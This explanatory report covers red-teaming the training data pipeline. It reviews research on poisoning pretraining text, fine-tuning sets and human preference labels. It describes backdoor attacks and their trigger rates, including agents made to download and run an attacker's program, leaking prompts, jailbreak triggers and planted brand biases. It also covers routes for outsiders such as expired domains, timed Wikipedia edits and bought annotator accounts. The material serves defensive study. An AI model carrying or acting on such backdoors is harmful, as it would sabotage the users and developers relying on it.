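# Red Teaming the Training Data Pipeline Rather Than the Deployed Model

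## What does it mean to red team a training data pipeline?

Pipeline red teaming is an authorised attempt to corrupt the data an AI model learns from, or to get bad data past the developer's checks, in order to find weak points before an attacker does. The training data pipeline is everything that turns raw sources into that data: collection, filtering, labelling, feedback, and the sets of examples and tasks for later training. Most red teaming of AI systems is output red teaming, in which testers choose inputs for a finished model and see whether they can make it misbehave. Its weakness is that many people outside the company write the material a model learns from, and some of them could change the model's behaviour in ways that no tester thinks to look for.

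### How a model gets its data, and who can write to it

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then on smaller datasets that make it a usable assistant. Few developers publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models.

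Most of their text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added academic PDFs, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub, where programmers share projects in folders called repositories. So anyone who can put up a web page, edit an encyclopedia article or publish a repository can add text at this stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what other people had published there. There is too much text for people to read it all. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens in its public summary of what went into GPT-6 Astra.

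Data filters, programs that remove unwanted items, come next. The Olmo team's first filters removed spam, heavily repetitive pages and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Another program then scored each document for quality. The team trained this scorer on examples of good text that included answers from an internet forum and logs of people chatting with AI systems, so the people who wrote those had a small, indirect influence on which documents were kept. The scores mattered a lot because the team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. To decide how much of each source to use, the team trained many proxy models, small models used to estimate how a given mix of data would affect the full-size one.

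Pretraining then ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. By this point, only insiders, or intruders with access to the company's storage and code, can still change anything. But the Olmo models were then trained on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, much of it synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Whoever controls the generating model, or the text it works from, can change what the synthetic data contains. One portion consists of question-and-answer flashcards derived from Reddit, which gives people who post there a second way to influence the training data.

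The datasets used in later stages of training are far smaller. Some contain demonstrations, which pair a request with a good answer. People used to write a modest number of these with care, but developers now collect or generate them in bulk. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, lists 4,921,933 examples from open datasets and other models' output. Contractors, anyone who uploads a popular dataset, and whoever runs the models that supply the answers can all put text into this data.

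Preference data records which of several answers a person or model preferred. Developers can train a second model to predict those preferences as a score, then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that score well. The people judging the answers are often not employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through outside platforms for tasks including preference selection. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the score, so whoever writes the tasks and checking programs influences the training instead. Models also do some of the supervising. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

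The last person to add training data is often a customer who fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Some developers offer fine-tuning as an online service, and others publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can fine-tune it on their own machines. The customer chooses the examples, but the people who wrote the documents used in them also contribute to the training data.

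Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the applications. Each inherits data it did not gather and needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, but that record is frequently missing.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two rates

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's weights or the training process. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes the same distinction in its definitions, but its summary extends the term to tampered models. The memorandum is also inconsistent about how real the danger is. One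 chapter calls such attacks "largely theoretical" in deployed language models, while the summary presents poisoning as a practical method already in use.

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or change its answers on one chosen subject. It can also create a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a small square of white pixels for an image classifier, or a phrase for a language model. It has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would activate the backdoor and become suspicious. A poisoned model can also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, which could affect its answers in many situations without any single phrase revealing it.

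Researchers describe such attacks with two fractions:

- Poison rate = poisoned items ÷ all items in the training data
- Attack success rate = test cases in which the planted behaviour appears ÷ test cases in which it should appear

The same poison rate can require very different amounts of work. For example, 0.01% of the *ZGCM-1* demonstrations is about 490 examples, which one person could write in a few weeks. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining text is 590 million tokens, or several thousand books. Much of the argument about pretraining attacks depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents, which experiments have to settle.

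Testers also run prompts without the trigger, because the attack success rate alone can't show that a model has a backdoor. If the planted behaviour appears in response to 180 of 200 prompts that contain the trigger, the rate is 90 percent. But a model that misbehaved on every prompt would score 100 percent, even though it would have an obvious fault rather than a backdoor.

### Where red teaming comes from

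*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to do much the same. In these computer security exercises, the owner of the target agrees to the attack and gets the results.

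Official definitions of AI red teaming remain broad. Vassilev and colleagues define it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, which doesn't restrict it to prompts. Practice has been narrower. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes the field's datasets as collections of adversarial or high-risk prompts for probing a model's behaviour. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports how the model handled difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. This work is useful and examines the product people will use, but the tester can vary only the input.

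### One coding assistant, five kinds of test

Suppose a company is building an assistant for programmers. It downloads a base model, trains it further on code scraped from public repositories, and pays contractors to rate pairs of suggestions. But someone has poisoned those repositories so that the assistant proposes insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears in a file. This is plausible because Vassilev and colleagues list code models that suggest insecure code among the known results of poisoning.

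An output red team would ask the assistant for malicious programs, try to talk it out of its refusals, and check its suggestions for security holes. This is usually black-box testing, meaning the team works only with inputs and outputs. The team would find many faults, quite possibly including some that matter more than the planted one, but it would find the planted one only if someone happened to type the phrase.

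The company probably also runs data quality checks. The *ZGCM-1* developers, for instance, used fixed rules and a model that graded examples on qualities such as educational value and logical soundness. They cut about half of their candidate demonstrations, and average results improved. Such filters may happen to catch crudely poisoned examples. But clear, well-commented code with one planted flaw could earn a high grade, because the grader measures how useful an example looks, without information about who wrote it or why. Hershkovitz adds that cleaning can remove the oddities that would have exposed the tampering.

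A security team cannot count on quality filters staying in place. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) presents evidence that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to beat training on Common Crawl directly. The experiments concern junk text rather than text written to do damage, but a developer who drops the filters because of this result also loses any protection they happened to give against malicious text.

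In a penetration test, specialists would try to break into the company's own systems, for example by logging in to the storage that holds the scraped code or taking over a contractor's account. Those routes are worth closing, but the attacker in this story uses neither, since publishing a repository involves no break-in. Majumdar and colleagues treat penetration testing as one narrow technique within red teaming, which in computer security also includes physical access and attempts to deceive staff.

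The company might then commission an alignment audit, an investigation of the trained model for hidden or unwanted goals. Auditors can do white-box testing, with access to the model's internals, so they may notice things that prompting would miss. An audit can also include work on the data. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, for example, combines an automated audit of behaviour and an analysis of the model's internals with a review of training data, which covers lying in reinforcement learning tasks among other problems. Auditors of a real product normally don't know in advance what problems it has, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it.

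A pipeline red team plants flaws in the training pipeline, with the company's consent, so it knows what the checks should catch. It could add canary samples, which are known bad items that test whether a filter or reviewer catches them, to a sealed copy of the scraped code. It could also arrange for a few raters to give skewed preferences, or give the engineers a base model with a harmless backdoor and see whether anyone notices. Then it counts what got through. It might also train a proxy model on the result, since poison that passes every check but never changes the model's behaviour is a smaller problem. The count is only as informative as the planted items are realistic, and a company that catches all of them may still miss those of a more skilled attacker.

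The company's red team can test what its engineers do with a suspicious base model, but it cannot test how outsiders gathered the training data for the one they downloaded. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) observes that many models with public weights come without the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline or the list of rejected sources. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that persist through a later user's fine-tuning.

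### The proposal to red team every stage

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" but not most of the practice. They think red teaming should challenge a plan while people can still change it, so testing a product that already exists misses the point. They propose micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, and macro-level red teaming, which covers all seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

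At the data stage, they want red teams to examine the quality of the data and also how the developer collects and stores it, who has access, and whether anyone can trace where it came from. They name poisoning as one danger and reliance on an outside source, as a single point of failure, as another. During design, the team should ask how someone could corrupt or intercept the flow of data, and during development it should look at third-party components and fine-tuning. For the coding assistant, the team would question the plan to use a stranger's base model before anyone downloads it.

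The paper argues from history and an analogy with computer security, and it reports no experiments. Its data section covers poisoning in about a sentence and gives no procedure for testing it. The paper concedes that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically, and that much of the necessary tooling does not exist yet. It also defines red teaming much more broadly than planting bad data. The process involves lawyers, managers and ethicists and begins with whether the project needs AI at all, so a company could accept the whole argument without spending anything on canaries.

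Still, the proposal adds the training data to a red team's targets, so a team with a limited budget has to divide its time between corrupting a copy of the training set and testing the finished model, where a fault of any origin can reach users. The right division depends first on how hard poisoning is, and then on which tests would catch it and what resources they would require.

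## How little poisoned text can corrupt a model during pretraining?

In a 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model the researchers tried, including one trained on 260 billion tokens. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. When another team tried to plant something more dangerous, 250 documents had no effect, and the attack needed hundreds of times as much text to work well. In both cases the researchers added the poison to the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it in from outside.

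### How outsiders could reach the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could poison a training dataset. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied what an attacker could do with a dataset that was already poisoned.

An attacker can poison a dataset by buying expired domains that it still links to. Large image collections such as LAION-400M give only a caption and a link for each picture, so every user has to download the pictures from the linked sites. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. Researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. When they simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images,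 or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

Attackers could also poison Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy keeps whatever a page contained when it was made. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of public edit records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates were higher for most of the other language editions they studied, reaching 25.3% for one. They concede that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

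They looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. The maintainers of six datasets have since published digital fingerprints of the original images, so that download software can reject any image that has changed. This check also rejects good data. In one collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

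### Four planted behaviours

Access to the training data matters only if the poison still affects the model after the developer has turned it into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The team then trained the models on clean demonstrations and preference data, as a developer would, and measured how much of the poison's effect remained.

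Three of the four planted behaviours survived all the clean training. The simplest was a backdoor that made the model answer with gibberish, which still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to produce gibberish. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this leaked more text than a handwritten attack on a clean model. The team also planted false or biased beliefs, such as a preference for one brand of printer. These needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

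The backdoor that failed was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that jailbreaking takes more poisoned examples than the other behaviours because the model has to learn to hold a coherent conversation from the poison alone. If so, the jailbreak might have worked on a better-trained model, and its failure is only weak evidence that safety training protects against this kind of attack.

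In tests at lower poison rates, the gibberish backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a real training set. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia could poison as much as 0.27% of the whole dataset. The doubts about the 6.5% figure apply to this estimate too, and the result also depends on how much of the dataset is Wikipedia. If attackers always needed to poison 0.1% of the data, that would reassure developers of large models, since poisoning Olmo 3 would take 5.9 billion tokens.

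### The same 250 documents at every size

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for making good use of a fixed amount of compute. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

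The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

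The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poison rate is that total divided by the size of each standard training set. The last column shows how many such documents a 0.1% rate would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
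| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the pattern held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved midpoint and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poison rate. The concentration of poison in each batch had a small effect. A model updates its weights after each batch of text, and the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when batches were heavily poisoned, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

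The timing of the poison hardly mattered either. Pythia learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison, whether training on them began early, halfway through or near the end. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned samples rather than 250. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because concentrating the poison this way is inefficient. The experiments support a roughly constant number for a given behaviour, but they don't show that it is 250 for every behaviour.

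Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor but also made it more precise. Just after poisoning, some models reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, and clean training soon corrected this. A tester who doesn't know the exact trigger would then be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's public service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the German backdoor at least 80% of the time across the same range. The equations the team fitted to these results imply that an attacker needs only three to five more poisoned examples when the clean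 data grows a hundredfold, though the team warns that other equations could fit about as well. Other training choices had a larger effect. For example, making each weight update smaller raised the number needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that can use software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no consistent relationship with their share of the data. Near the threshold number of examples, the outcome also depended on the run's random starting conditions.

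### Why a fixed number changes the threat

If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets would help protect developers. Each new model trains on more text, so an attacker would have to write more and place it on more websites, and would eventually be detected. If poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same while the number of pages they could use keeps growing.

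An attack on Wikipedia could be small as a share of the training data but large in number of documents. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would reach about 0.004% of the collection. That share is far below the earlier estimate of 0.27%, but it is still hundreds of thousands of documents, because Wikipedia has millions of articles.

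The figure of 0.067% comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied a less obvious way in, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that text posted on a random page would end up in a training set by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
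- When they substituted their own text for a comment, it survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time.
- About 5.5% of what remained passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they edited stored copies of pages rather than live sites, so their estimate leaves out spam protection that would block some of the posts. A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 of the much longer poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while those documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

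A fixed number also makes filters harder to rely on, since removing half of the 250 documents would still leave more than the 100 that failed, and an attacker can plant extra documents to make up for those removed. For a pipeline red team, the number of planted documents is therefore at least as important to record as the percentage. A test that poisons 0.1% of a small proxy model's data could involve thousands of documents and reveal little about an attacker who can place only a few hundred.

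The fixed number applies to backdoors, and probably not to an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured that kind of damage in models similar to OLMo. If ε is the poison rate and P is the model's perplexity on clean text, they define the damage as

Δ(ε) = P(poisoned model) ÷ P(clean model) − 1

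In their training runs, the damage Δ was roughly proportional to some power of ε, the share of poison in the data. They prove that under simple assumptions the power should be 2. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where its error is lowest. A little poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the error rises with the square of the distance. Halving the share of poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The powers they measured were not whole numbers, and they suggest the simple assumptions fail because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. But the damage still depends on the share of poison, so an attacker who wants the same general damage in a model trained on ten times the data would need roughly ten times the poison.

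The difference probably arises because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model learned from the poison. With general damage, clean text on every subject the model learns about works against the poison.

### Do 250 documents work for a dangerous backdoor?

Gibberish output is a nuisance that users would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. They left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data.

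The follow-up paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a fairly clear answer for one dangerous case. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the program at any time. The team poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained each model on clean demonstrations and preference data, and with clean reinforcement learning.

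At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger, and even more on how the poisoned documents were written. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the largest agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and on a single attempt 50.9% of the time on average. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text the agent was reading, those figures fell to 10.5% and 1.8%. With the file-path trigger and the same poison rate, a different style of poisoned document reduced the 32-attempt figure from 92.7% to 3.2%.

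None of the runs with 250 documents produced the malicious command, but these documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment. The reported rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and even there the success rate over 32 attempts was at most 1.4%. The backdoor was reliable at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to around half a million documents.

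It isn't clear that the number of poisoned documents alone determines how well this backdoor works. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on two and a half times as much text, reached only 0.8%. If only the number mattered, the larger model should have done about as well. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at 0.1% varied a great deal, so the difference could be due to chance.

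### Does the backdoor survive safety training?

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through later training, but they tried to remove the German backdoor by training on examples in which the model answered German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This case favours the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Developers can write such examples for harms they expect, like answering dangerous questions, but they have no reason to write them for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

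Ordinary clean training has a weaker record of removing backdoors. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived it at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and the malicious command of Hu and colleagues survived three stages of it. The first of those stages even made the backdoor behaviour more frequent. After pretraining, before it had learned the format of a conversation, one run of the largest model showed the behaviour on only 1.3% of prompts, so a team that tested only the pretrained model might have missed the backdoor. After training on clean demonstrations, every run exceeded 80%.

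Biased beliefs are harder to judge. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, models of every size favoured the chosen company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did, before any further training. Training on clean demonstrations reduced this to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a shift of 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from noise. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after clean training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they used different data for that training. A planted preference would be the closest of these behaviours to a secret loyalty, but it is much simpler, because a secret loyalty would have to influence answers on subjects the poison never mentioned.

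### What remains untested in larger models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many. If 250 documents were still enough to corrupt that model, the poison would make up roughly one token in 24 million, a far smaller fraction than any published experiment has tested.

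In the agent experiment, success with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, although all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Repeating high-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 developers did, would multiply the effect of any poison among them if repeats count like new documents. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the more selective training phase that often follows affects the poison.

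They also planted one fixed command, which a model can memorise. The poisoned coding assistant described earlier would have to write a different flaw into each program, and their experiment does not establish that poisoned pretraining text could teach a model to do this and that the behaviour would last.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers measure this by adding harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones remain at the end. This would test the real pipeline at full scale, and it would add little to the cost of a run the developer was already paying for. However, the developer would have to be willing to release a model with a backdoor in it, or trust that it could remove the backdoor.

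## How can labels and human feedback be corrupted?

Companies pay people to judge which of a model's answers are better, so anyone who gets hired for this work, or buys the account of someone who was, can influence the model directly. In experiments, corrupting between 0.5% and 5% of the preference data made models produce harmful answers when a trigger appeared. Labelling platforms check their workers mostly for carelessness rather than sabotage.

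### Inside a labelling operation

A worker opens an account with a platform, passes a test and reads the client's instructions. The labelling interface, usually a web page, then shows a prompt with two answers, and the worker picks the better one. The platform mixes in check questions with known answers. It may also send each item to several people and measure how often they agree. Someone then exports the labels for training. Label Studio, which sells labelling software, advertises side-by-side comparison and an export for training reward models.

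A pipeline red team could start with the accounts that annotators use. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for platforms including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific, so the person doing the work may not be the one the platform approved. One person can also run several accounts, which makes that person's votes look independent. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes software that groups accounts by how similarly they behave, but warns that attackers may recognise the check questions and disguise themselves. With the platform's consent, one tester could operate several accounts and see whether anyone notices.

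Labelling instructions go to every worker, so changing one sentence in them could do more damage than many dishonest workers. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the labelling company Scale AI kept client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and some of the files were editable. The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for Google. A red team could alter the instructions for a dummy project and count the labels that change before a manager notices.

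Hershkovitz points out that malicious workers can do more harm if they choose which items to label, so testers could try to get several of their accounts assigned to the same item.

Check questions are the most common defence. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a labelling platform. Workers began with ten check questions, then received pages of nine real tasks and one check question. They had to get at least 70% of the check questions right. Three workers labelled each real task.

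Good check questions are expensive to write, so platforms reuse a small set, and workers who compare notes can identify them. Checco and colleagues simulated this with the records of two real jobs. In the larger one, the 230 workers could have skipped about half the questions and still passed if everyone had colluded. With only 10% colluding, they would have saved almost no time. When real workers used a tool that flagged suspected checks, they spent longer on those questions but didn't neglect the others.

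Wrong answers are hard to define in preference data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that people reasonably prefer different answers, so disagreement doesn't prove carelessness. They recommend check questions that look like normal ones but have a nearly certain answer. In a trial on Prolific, these revealed more about workers' behaviour than standard attention checks did. But they model a bad worker as someone who makes too little effort. A saboteur might work hard, answer the clear questions honestly and lie only about one subject. Testers could do the same and count how many of their false labels the platform accepts.

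Even obviously bad work can get past a platform's checks. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors flooded a Scale AI project for Google with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. Many still got paid, but that doesn't show that Google trained on their work.

An employee or intruder could also change labels after review, when no check question or vote would catch it. To test this, the red team could alter a few approved labels in a copy of the export and see whether the training software rejects the file. A digital fingerprint made at approval would expose the change, but not labels that were already wrong.

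### How a preference changes the model

Developers call the model that learns to score answers from preference data a reward model, and the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference between two answers' scores, r, predicts which one a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely, so swapping a label pushes both scores in the wrong direction. A dishonest annotator doesn't label the new answers that the main model writes during reinforcement learning, so they can affect those answers only through the reward model.

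Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes that intermediate step. It uses the same formula, but calculates the score from the main model itself:

r(A) = β × log(probability of A in the model being trained ÷ probability of A in the original model)

Each label therefore directly trains the main model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

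*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers during training, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. This protects subjects like mathematics, where a program can check the result, but the attacker could still target the training tasks or the checking program.

### From 5% of the labels to 0.5%

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test of a malicious annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used 42,537 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a small share of these, Rando and Tramèr added a trigger to the prompt and swapped which answer was labeled less harmful.

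Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons, was enough to make the reward model unreliable when the trigger was present. A reward model with 7 billion parameters then scored the safer answer higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Without the trigger it was as accurate as before, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which used poisoned preferences to make models promote a chosen name, also found its attack hard to detect from reward models' evaluation scores.

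The main model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model, so a red team that tested only the reward model would have overstated the danger. The main model stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000) were poisoned, though 3% was enough when Rando and Tramèr doubled the reinforcement learning or attacked only one topic. They thought poisoning 5% would probably be impractical.

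DPO proved easier to attack. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same dataset and reported that poisoning 0.5% of it was enough to make the model harmful, compared with the 3% to 4% they attributed to the earlier work. But their attacker first trained a clean copy of the model and used it to find the most influential comparisons. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers were after five passes through the data, when the trigger was present.

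| Comparisons poisoned | Picked at random | Picked for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons at random had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. Choosing the 0.5% for their influence had about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random. The result was weaker in another model, Mistral 7B, where 0.5% poisoning scored 1.62 on a separate measure of harm, compared with 4.57 for 1% and 6.22 for 4%.

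An ordinary annotator can't search the whole dataset for the best comparisons to corrupt. Which comparisons are best also depends on the model, and Llama 2's most influential ones barely overlapped with those of the other two models tested. The 0.5% figure therefore applies better to an insider who can edit the finished dataset than to a contractor who labels only the comparisons they are given. Other research also suggests that it matters which comparisons are corrupted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them, and a newer attack that flips a small, carefully chosen set of existing labels.

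The attack also needed a trigger in the prompt. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt about 25% of the data, even when they picked the most influential comparisons, and they called this impractical. A red team should therefore test whether workers can change the prompts as well as the labels.

### Can ordinary users do it with ratings?

Some developers also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users control their prompts and ratings, but the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who prompts a model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then gives that statement a thumbs-up. They mainly used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious.

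Afterwards, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in a multiple-choice question 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% when the researchers mixed the malicious ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, a ratio of one to 100. As in the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

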